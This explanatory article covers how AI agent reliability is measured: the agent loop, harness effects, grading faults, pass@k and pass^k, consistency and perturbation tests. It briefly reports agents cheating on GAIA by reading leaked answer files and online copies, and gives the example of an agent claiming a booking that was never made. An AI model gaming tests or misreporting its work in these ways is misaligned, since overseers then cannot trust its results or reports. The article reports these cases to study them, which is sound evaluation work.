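# How reliable AI agents are in real-world tasks, and what they can and cannot do

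## What AI agents are and how their success is measured

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by acting through software. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text. If it has tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an airline's booking system, and can keep working after its first response, it can open files, change records, send messages and write programs with little or no help from a person. Anthropic, which builds agents, reports in its testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that agents that write code, do research, talk to customers and operate desktop programs are all in wide use. It is harder to say how far people can rely on them, partly because testers measure success in several ways, and an agent can do very well on one measure and poorly on another.

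### The agent loop

Agents run on a cycle that engineers call the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, but the same cycle applies to office work. For example, a bookkeeper with a folder of forty receipts and a card statement might ask an agent to list every charge that has no receipt.

1. Request. The software around the model places the bookkeeper's message in a longer text, the prompt, which also holds standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and details such as the current folder.
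2. Plan. The model processes the prompt and writes a response. This may include a short plan: read the statement, read the receipts, match them by date and amount.
3. Tool call. The response includes a request to use a tool, for instance a command that lists the files in the folder. The model only writes the request, and the surrounding software runs the command.
4. Result. The software adds the command's output, here forty file names, to the end of the prompt.
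5. Next action. The model processes the longer prompt and writes another response, perhaps a request to open the first receipt. The cycle of calls and results repeats, and each result can change what comes next. Two charges of $18.40 on one day might send the agent back to the times printed on the receipts.
6. Stop. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the bookkeeper instead of another tool call.

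This loop does not guarantee that the work is right. If the agent's last message reports 37 matches and three missing receipts, the loop ends whether or not those numbers are correct. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the state it left behind. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database has no reservation.

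The prompt also grows at every step, because each tool result stays in it. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), and Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it reports back. To stay within that limit, Codex CLI replaces the history with a shorter version once it passes a set length.

### The model and the harness

The software around the model is called the harness, or sometimes the scaffold. It consists of the standing instructions, the tools, the way tool results return to the model, and the rules for trimming the history when it gets too long. Codex CLI and Claude Code are harnesses, while GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are models that run inside a harness. A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of grading, always measures the model and harness together, though the score is often published under the model's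 name alone.

The harness can change an agent's score considerably. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark: 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, object that almost all such comparisons run each combination of model and harness only once, even though an unchanged agent's score also varies from run to run. They tested seven models in three harnesses on software repairs and repeated many of the runs. No harness was consistently better than the others, and on the hardest tasks, changing the harness altered about as many results as repeating a run with the same harness.

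They did find problems with particular pairings of model and harness. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below its two rivals. This deficit was associated with responses hitting a length limit, since OpenCode does not resume responses that are cut off. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the same rivals.

How much the harness affects model rankings also depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how closely rankings agree when only the harness changes, on a scale where 1 is full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and 0.15 on the web-browsing benchmark OnlineMind2Web, though both figures have wide margins of error. A claim that one model beats another by a few points therefore means little unless readers know which harness was used.

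### Structured and unstructured tasks

The receipts job is a structured task if the goal is explicit, the information is complete (every receipt is in the folder and legible), the environment stays stable while the agent works, and a program can check the answer against a known list. It is an unstructured task if the bookkeeper writes only "sort out March", some receipts are in a colleague's email, the expenses website changed its layout last week, and the accountant will judge by eye whether the result is good enough. Plenty of office work falls between the two. Anthropic's practical test for a well-specified task is that two experts in the field, working separately, should agree on whether an attempt passed. A market survey will often fail that test because experts disagree about what counts as comprehensive.

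It is hard to write tasks with exactly one correct outcome, even on purpose. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, first released in 2024, in which an agent handles retail orders or airline reservations for a customer. A second language model plays the customer, a written policy states what the agent may do, and each task is meant to have exactly one correct final database state. Yao, Shinn and colleagues ran every retail task more than forty times to find ambiguities. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, still judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail ones too vague. One instruction tells the customer to pay with "the credit card" when two cards are on file, and the answer key accepts only one of them.

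Tighter task structure may make agents more reliable, but the evidence is suggestive at best because it comes from only two benchmarks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, whose more open-ended tasks involve web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. Across two years of model releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. The researchers suggest τ-bench's tighter structure as one explanation, but acknowledge that difficulty or the test procedure may also play a part.

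Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a statement about reliability is valid only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. A structured benchmark already includes the first two, but for office work someone has to write them.

### Three ways of grading

Automatic tests are programs that inspect the result. τ-bench is a clean case. Each run earns a reward

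$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the expected one, and the second only if the agent's messages contain the required facts, such as the amount of a refund. Tests like this are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they miss whatever their authors did not foresee.

Some tests are too strict. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher at Anthropic then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the answer key had "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that other tasks involved chance and could not be reproduced exactly. With repairs and a less restrictive harness, the score was 95%. Other tests are too lenient. In τ-bench, an agent can get full marks for returning an item without the customer confirmation that the policy requires. *Who Guards the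 Benchmarks?* (2026) points to both faults in coding benchmarks, where test suites reject working solutions and accept wrong ones. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes a different fault in MedAgentBench, a benchmark of work with medical records. The agent is told that its change went through, but no record changes, and the grader scores the agent's message.

Rubrics suit work with many acceptable results. A rubric is a list of written criteria, and a person or another language model marks the work against each one. For the receipts job, it might include "explains every unmatched charge" and "totals agree with the statement". A model can give the same work different marks on different days, so Anthropic recommends checking its marks against those of human experts. Rubrics also miss any quality not on the list. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found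 that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the rubrics of a benchmark of long office tasks, but lower in ratings of how well the finished work was presented.

The remaining method compares the agent's work with what a paid professional produced for the same brief. A judge decides which is better, or whether the agent's work is at least as good. This comes closest to what an employer wants to know, and it doesn't require a complete list of criteria in advance. But it is slow and expensive, and expert judges disagree with each other. Because the verdict is relative, an agent's work can be rated better than careless human work and still be unusable. A judge who sees only a finished spreadsheet may also miss a wrong formula if the layout is tidy.

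### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

Once a grader has marked each run as a success or a failure, someone has to add up the results. Suppose an agent attempts each task *n* times and succeeds *c* times. The success rate is the average of *c/n* over all tasks:

$$\text{success rate} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\frac{c}{n}\right]$$

Two other measures describe groups of *k* runs. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of the *k* runs succeeds. The second, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the chance that all of them do. Yao and colleagues give these estimates:

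$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right] \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\right]$$

The bracketed pairs count combinations. For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five runs on a task and *k* is 3, there are ten ways to pick three runs. Four of those groups contain only successes, so pass^3 is 0.4. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@3 is 1. When *k* is 1, both measures equal the success rate.

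If every run of a task succeeds independently with probability *p*, the formulas shrink to 1 − (1 − *p*)^k for pass@k and *p*^k for pass^k, and the two drift apart quickly:

| Chance of success in one run | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 75% | 98.4% | 42.2% | over 99.9% | 10.0% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 72.9% | over 99.9% | 43.0% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 97.0% | over 99.9% | 92.3% |

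Code-generation researchers were the first to adopt pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits their work because a test suite can pick out the working program. It is of little use to a bookkeeper who has three different lists and cannot tell which is right. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, with τ-bench in 2024 for work where customers expect the same service every time. GPT-4o, then among the strongest models, had a success rate of about 61% on the retail tasks and a pass^8 of about 25%.

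That 25% is low, but much higher than the table's logic would suggest. If GPT-4o had a 61% chance of solving every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and others rarely. This means a success rate alone is not enough to calculate pass^k. For example, two agents can both have a success rate of 75%. If one has a 75% chance of solving each task, its pass^8 is 10%. If the other always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass^8 is 75%. The second agent is far easier to work with, since people can learn which tasks not to give it.

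### When the answer key is wrong

All of these measures depend on a correct grader. When Cuadron and colleagues checked τ-bench by hand, they found a retail task whose answer key exchanged an item for the identical item, although the policy requires a different option. In an airline task, the key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delay, although the policy allows no certificate when the customer has neither changed nor cancelled the reservation. An agent could pass these tasks only by breaking the policy in the way the key expected.

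Rabanser and colleagues, citing that audit, report that 24 of the 50 airline tasks contain errors. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents, gives the same count on its page *τ-bench (airline, original)*. Its page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists the kinds of error, including wrong passenger details, ambiguous requests and past dates that made the requested booking impossible.

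Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the faults capped airline scores at roughly 70%, however capable the agent. GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the original airline tasks and 78.9% on their corrected version. They also clarified vague instructions, so the answer keys do not account for the whole difference. HAL instead drops the 24 tasks. The highest score on its list is 58.8% with all 50 tasks and 83.1% with the remaining 26, though some of that rise could come from an easier mix of tasks. The best agent on the cleaned list still failed about one run in six, so bad keys explain many of the recorded failures but not all.

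Wrong answer keys distort measures of an agent's confidence as well as its success rate. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence will look overconfident if it is marked wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the match between stated confidence and results improved the most, while consistency between runs did not reliably improve.

The grading software can also fail, even when the answer key is correct. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, examined why HAL's general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for the airline benchmark by 13 points on tasks that involve the database. The grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and the general-purpose agent often signed off without triggering that formal ending. As a result, only 51% of its runs were graded, and HAL recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded those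 runs under the benchmark's own rule, the agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that required no change to the database, which an agent can pass by changing nothing. On tasks that did require a change, the rate rose from 28% to 33%. The error was worryingly easy to miss because 30% looked like an ordinary score. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and posted a notice.

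The computers used to run the tests also affect scores, though less. Engineers at Anthropic found that agents scored 1.54 points higher on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, when they had five times as much memory. This difference is trivial for most purposes, but it can decide a close ranking. For gross errors, Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the task itself is most likely at fault.

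### Where the strongest agents stand in late 2026

The best current agents are far more capable than GPT-4o was in the first τ-bench results. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents in unfamiliar environments, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, where agents operate a desktop computer for about 40 minutes per task and earn credit for partly finished work. The model also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous bound of 240. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of technical command-line tasks, it scored 57.9%, close to the 55.8% scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra did less well on routine business workflows, scoring 41.4% on AutomationBench, although GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 18.1%. Artificial Analysis measured 69% for Astra on its own implementation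 of the same benchmark, so scores depend on how the test is run as well as on the model. These September figures probably understate what agents can do by December, because the best score on a broad capability index kept by the research group Epoch AI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

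## Different results from the same task

An agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in the next, with the same model, harness and instructions. For example, an airline's agent might approve the same refund request in three runs out of five and refuse it in the other two, under the same policy. Rabanser and colleagues use this case to explain why a success rate isn't enough. Two customers with the same claim could get different answers, and the airline could be liable for the difference.

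### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues borrowed their approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have to show that a system behaves predictably before anyone relies on it. They divided reliability into four dimensions and defined twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Do repeated runs match? | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used |
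| Robustness | Does performance hold up when conditions change? | Tool faults, changes in the environment, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does stated confidence match results? | Calibration, discrimination, and the Brier score, which combines the two |
| Safety | Does the agent break rules, and how badly? | Compliance, severity of harm |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The tasks were 165 from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that have no known errors. Further runs included tool failures, reworded instructions and changed data formats.

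The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because good scores elsewhere could hide rare but severe harm. Over about two years of releases, success rates climbed steadily while overall reliability improved only a little. Agents' stated confidence came closer to their actual results, but consistency barely changed.

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online companion, gives more detail on the newest models in the set: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four had noticeably higher success rates than earlier models, but their reliability did not rise nearly as fast. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, so its trend leaves out the strongest current agents.

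The researchers also found that agents could cheat on GAIA. The answers were in a folder that the agents could open, file paths revealed the name of the benchmark, and some agents found copies of the answers online. An agent that copies the correct answer will be right every time, so these leaks could have inflated consistency as well as success. The researchers fixed the leaks for the final version of the study.

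### Outcome consistency

The most important of the consistency metrics is outcome consistency, which describes whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task. Rabanser and colleagues calculate it as

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat{p}_t - 1\right)^2$$

where *T* is the number of tasks and $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs that succeed on task *t*. With five runs, a task can get these scores:

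| Successes in five runs | Share of successes | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at 0.25 when successes and failures are equally common. Dividing the variance by that maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), which equals (2*p* − 1)². Several readers spotted a mistake in the formula used in an earlier version of the study. That formula gave zero to every task with mixed results, so four successes in five scored the same as three.

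An agent that always fails has the same outcome consistency as one that always succeeds, so the measure means little without the success rate. The least accurate agent on the tracker has a success rate of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80. The most accurate agent has a success rate of 80.0%, but its outcome consistency is only slightly higher, at 0.85. The lowest outcome consistency, 0.55, belongs to an agent that succeeds about half the time.

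Rabanser and colleagues call outcome consistency low across all models. The scores run from 0.55 to 0.87, but they are easier to interpret as shares of tasks with mixed results. The agent with the best overall reliability scored 0.83. With five runs per task, this means that between 18% and 27% of its tasks had mixed results, depending on whether the typical split was three to two or four to one. For the agent at 0.55, the range is 47% to 70%. The scores slightly overstate consistency, because five runs will sometimes agree by chance. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average about 0.2 instead of 0.

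### Changes in order and cost

Two runs can also reach the same result through different sequences of actions. Suppose an agent looking for missing receipts opens the card statement, opens the receipts, matches them and writes its list. In the next run, it opens the receipts before the statement. Both runs contain the same mix of actions, so the agent scores 1 for consistency in the mix. To score consistency in the order, Rabanser and colleagues count the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into the other, then divide by the length of the longer sequence. Here, two substitutions in a sequence of four actions give a difference of 0.5, so the consistency score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

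All 15 agents on the tracker score higher for repeating the same mix of actions between runs (0.77 to 0.90) than for repeating their order (0.58 to 0.78). Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when" and attribute it to unstable planning. I would expect some gap anyway, since two runs with the same actions in the same order must also have the same mix, but two runs with the same mix can differ in order.

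How much the order of tool calls matters is less clear. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) studied agents that call tools with fixed formats and found the order fairly stable. Agents scored 0.87 for choosing the same tools in the same order, but 0.69 for filling in the same details, such as search terms. Agents got 90.2% of results correct when the sequence of tools was more stable and 61.2% when it was less stable. Variation in the details was not significantly linked to success.

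Taking similar steps on each run is poor evidence that an agent's answer is right, because easy tasks tend to produce both consistent behavior and correct answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate and most consistent model, averaging 2.3 different action sequences per task, compared with 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. But on hard tasks, 52 of the 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently ended in a wrong answer.

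Cost varies too. For each resource, such as money, time or calls to the model, Rabanser and colleagues divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean. They average these ratios and convert the result to a score:

$$C_{\text{res}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\frac{\sigma_r}{\mu_r}\right)$$

*R* is the set of resources, and σ and μ are the standard deviation and mean for each resource. The tracker's scores of 0.68 to 0.81 correspond to a typical spread of roughly 20% to 40% of the average cost. On GAIA, costs became less predictable as tasks got harder, and Gemini models and many Claude models took far more actions on the hard tasks. A company that pays for each call would need to budget for that.

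### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so in principle every run should be identical.

In practice the probabilities themselves shift slightly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ typically gets 0, but if it starts with 10²⁰, subtracts 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order of the calculations. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab identifies changes in batch size, caused by changing server load,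 as the main reason identical requests get different outputs (quoted in Willison, 2025). The shifts in probability are tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher.

Two runs of the same task can first differ by a single token, and the agent then builds on that token for the rest of the run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured the effect in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs. They ran three coding models in two harnesses, ten times each, at both the recommended temperature and zero. An agent's success rate differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of its ten repeats. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. With the model DeepSWE-preview in one harness, it delayed the first difference between two runs from about the fifth token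 to the 56th, but also cut the success rate from 31.4% to 20.4%.

A small difference between two runs can decide whether an agent succeeds. In one repair task, the agent had to add a method to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. In one run, the agent then planned to search for a particular piece of code. It found the right file but put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other run, it planned to check the source code more generally, found the correct place, and the repair passed.

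*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to differences late in a run, because an agent may reasonably explore in different ways at first, while late differences suggest that it still hasn't settled on a course. That makes sense when the early exploration is harmless, but in the Django case the decisive difference came almost at the start.

Engineers can make a model produce the same output each time it receives the same input. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that does this with an average slowdown of about 34%. The software removes variation in the model's calculations, but websites and other tools can still return different results. It also doesn't make the model's answers correct, so an agent that fails a task will fail the same way each time it runs under the same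 conditions.

Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero where they could, but users cannot set it for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Those models ran at their default settings, so randomness in how they choose words may explain some of their variation. On τ-bench, the language model that plays the customer can also word its replies differently from run to run.

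Some variation comes from the task itself. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out that a model may give conflicting answers because a question has several reasonable readings, or because it has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions to avoid both problems and put each one to 16 leading models 20 times. On average, the models took the equivalent of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question, where 1 would mean no conflict. This suggests that clearer instructions could remove some of the variation, but the models answered single questions without tools, so the result doesn't show that agents are consistent over long tasks.

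### Whether larger models are less consistent

Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They attribute this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. Part of the pattern may also arise because a weak model that fails the same tasks every time gets a high score for outcome consistency.

A related dispute concerns how to measure inconsistency in language models in general. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates errors that a model repeats (bias) from errors that change between attempts (variance), and measures incoherence as variance divided by total error. Graham and colleagues report that the study found this share grows as models get larger, but they object that the measure penalizes accuracy. In their worked example, a model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum incoherence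 score of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scores 0.125.

Graham and colleagues then applied four other measures, including how often two attempts at the same question disagree, to three families of models. On all four, the largest model in each family was more consistent than the smallest. This is a strong objection to the original measure, but the new results come from multiple-choice questions, so they don't settle whether larger models make less consistent agents.

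### Repeated everyday tasks

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) has the best recent figures on repeated attempts at the same task. It tested 19 models on 100 everyday tasks in folders of messy files. Each agent attempted each task three times in every combination of harness and effort setting. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average success rate, 62.5%. It succeeded at least once in three runs on 75.1% of tasks (pass@3) and in all three runs on 48.8% (pass^3).

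If GPT-6 Astra had the same 62.5% chance on every task, the figures would be very different:

$$\text{pass@}3 = 1 - 0.375^3 \approx 95\% \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}3 = 0.625^3 \approx 24\%$$

So its failures are concentrated in some tasks. It solved about half the tasks every time, never solved a quarter, and solved the remaining quarter only sometimes, succeeding in about half of the runs on those tasks. A task solved three times could still fail on a fourth run. The figures are averages over five harnesses and three effort settings, so the same task can fall into different groups in different setups.

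Dividing pass^3 by the success rate gives a more practical number, the chance that the other two runs succeed if one run did:

| Model | Success rate | pass^3 | Chance that the other two runs also succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 79% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 47.4% | 26.0% | 55% |
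| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |

Across all the combinations of model and harness that Koc and colleagues tested, the average success rate was 42.9%. Agents succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 59.9% of tasks (pass@3) and in all three on 26.5% (pass^3).

Some of this variation may come from the grader. A language model judged 90 of the 100 tasks, and a run passed only if it met every criterion, so one wrong verdict could turn a success into a failure. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 89.9% of the 278 individual verdicts checked. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, acknowledges that the judge graded each run only once, so some differences between runs may come from the judge rather than the agent. Nobody has measured how many. Agents would look less consistent than they are if the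 judge gave different verdicts on equivalent work, though not if it made the same mistake every time.

None of these studies had people repeat the tasks, so they cannot show whether agents are less consistent than the employees who would otherwise do the work. Rabanser and colleagues note that people typically answer more than 90% of GAIA's questions correctly, but not how often the same person would answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time.

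### Whether consistency needs its own measure

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, so a separate measure of consistency would be redundant for agents that reached that point. Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with a 99% success rate scores at least 0.96, however its failures are distributed across tasks. But an agent with a 62.5% success rate could score anywhere from about 0.06 to 1, depending on that distribution.

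ShellBench gives the objection some support, because the models with the highest success rates also tend to repeat their successes more often. But Claude Opus 5.5 is more likely to repeat a success than Muse Wonder Full, even though their success rates are almost the same. Rabanser and colleagues add that researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as agents improve, so agents may not get near-perfect scores on realistic work for some time. Until then, people need to know whether an agent fails the same tasks each time.

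Another objection is that people sometimes want varied behaviour. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is not much use, and an agent that can do a task in several ways may cope better when one is blocked. Rabanser and colleagues accept this and suggest leaving consistency of actions out of the score where variety is useful. That seems right for how an agent does a task, but the objection is weaker for outcomes, because someone who asks for new ideas still wants usable ones every time.

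Variation between attempts can also help in work such as software repair, where tests can identify an attempt that succeeded. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, DeepSWE-preview had a success rate of 34.4% in one harness. It solved 52.9% of the repairs at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

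## Changes in wording, tools and websites

An agent that gets the same result every time under identical conditions can still fail when the conditions change. For example, one customer might ask to "cancel my subscription" and another to "end my plan", meaning the same thing. A booking system might change its date format from 3 December 2026 to 2026-12-03. Testers measure the effect of such changes with a perturbation test. They run a set of tasks, change something that should not affect the correct result, run the tasks again and compare the success rates.

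### How to read the ratio

Rabanser and colleagues turn the comparison into a single number:

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{original}}},\ 1\right)$$

Acc (accuracy) is the agent's success rate on the changed or original tasks. If the rate falls from 80% to 72%, the ratio is 0.72/0.80 = 0.9, so the agent kept 90% of its original success rate. The score is capped at 1, even if the agent does better after the change.

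The ratio makes it possible to compare strong and weak agents, but it hides how weak the weak ones are:

| Original success rate | After the change | Points lost | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 8 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 9% | 1 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1 |

The agent in the last row has a perfect score but fails nine times in ten. When success rates are low, a single task can also change the ratio a lot. If an agent solves five tasks before the change and four after it, the ratio is 0.8.

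Even a strong agent's ratio can mislead. If an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks, and after a rewording fails eight of those but solves eight that it failed before, its ratio is 1 although 16 results changed. A fall from 80% to 76% may also be due to chance, since Bjarnason and colleagues saw an unchanged agent's success rate differ by up to 6 percentage points between repeats. Chance should raise the second score about as often as it lowers it, but the formula ignores the rises, so an agent that the change doesn't affect will tend to score slightly below 1.

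### Paraphrases, faults and formats

Rabanser and colleagues ran three perturbation tests as part of their wider study of reliability:

| Test | What they changed |
|---|---|
| Wording | GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task |
| Tool faults | Tools failed with a probability of 0.2, for example because of a login error |
| Data formats and names | Tools had different names, or returned the same data in another format |

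Most agents coped well with the faults and the new formats, but paraphrased requests lowered some models' success rates much more than others'. The latest models were generally a little better, though many remained sensitive to wording. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive, since a broken tool looks like a bigger problem than a reworded sentence. One likely reason is that a broken tool usually returns an error message, which the agent can read before it retries or tries another way, while nothing alerts the agent when it has misread a request.

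A paraphrase test also requires paraphrases that keep the original meaning. If a rewording drops a condition such as "only if the fee is under $50", the task has changed, and a different result doesn't show that the agent is unreliable. But real customers don't choose their words to suit an agent, which is why Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the study, calls sensitivity to wording a critical concern.

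Nearly every model scores close to 1 on the tests of faults and formats, so these tests can't be used to distinguish the models and may be too easy. Rabanser and colleagues also caution that they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. A company that moves to a new database or redesigns its website changes far more at once than the format of a date.

### Small variations on easy questions

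*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on variations of questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered single questions without tools, so the results don't show how agents perform on tasks.

The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants, which might rename the objects, reorder the clauses or alter the picture. The variants need the same skill but can have different answers, so this is a looser test than a strict perturbation test. Each model answered every question six times. From those answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get a whole family right on four tries per question, or 16 correct answers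 out of 16. These are the five best models:

| Model | Correct on one try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

The five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on one try, but averaged 86% when all 16 answers to a question had to be correct. Some drop is inevitable with so many chances to fail. If GPT-6.2 Astra had the same 97.8% chance of answering correctly on every question, it would get all 16 answers right on only about 70% of questions. It did much better because most of its errors fell on a few questions that it almost always got wrong.

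Models that answered one version of a question correctly sometimes failed another. When one of the 12 best models made any mistake in a family of four versions, it usually did so on only one version and got the other three right on all six tries. The models also tended to make mistakes on the same version. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three caused few errors. This makes it harder to learn what a model can do by trying one or two examples.

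The failure rates would probably be lower on ordinary questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly. People answered the original questions correctly 90.8% of the time, even though the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three in four people solved. The best models were therefore at least as accurate as a typical person on a single try. No one answered the same question twice, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

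About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, most often by misjudging a position or path or by miscounting objects. The share is high partly because 58% of the questions include an image, but extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for getting all 16 right by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions, but by only 3.1 points on vision questions.

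### Working from screenshots

Weak vision matters for agents because many operate software by looking at screenshots, but it has little effect on short office jobs. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) covers 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, where agents had only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, including credit for partly correct files.

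Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra lost no points to faulty clicking, typing or saving. Most of the points the leading models lost came from two tasks that required following a drawn line, which is similar to the path-following that caused many errors in Humanity's First Exam. Agents can often avoid the problem by working on the files directly. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher with code tools than with a browser, at a third to half of the cost.

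### Long jobs on a changing desktop

Agents do much worse when jobs are longer and new information arrives during the work. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) consists of 108 desktop jobs that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim using a guide, receipts, bank records and an earlier report, and a new email partway through changes what it should claim.

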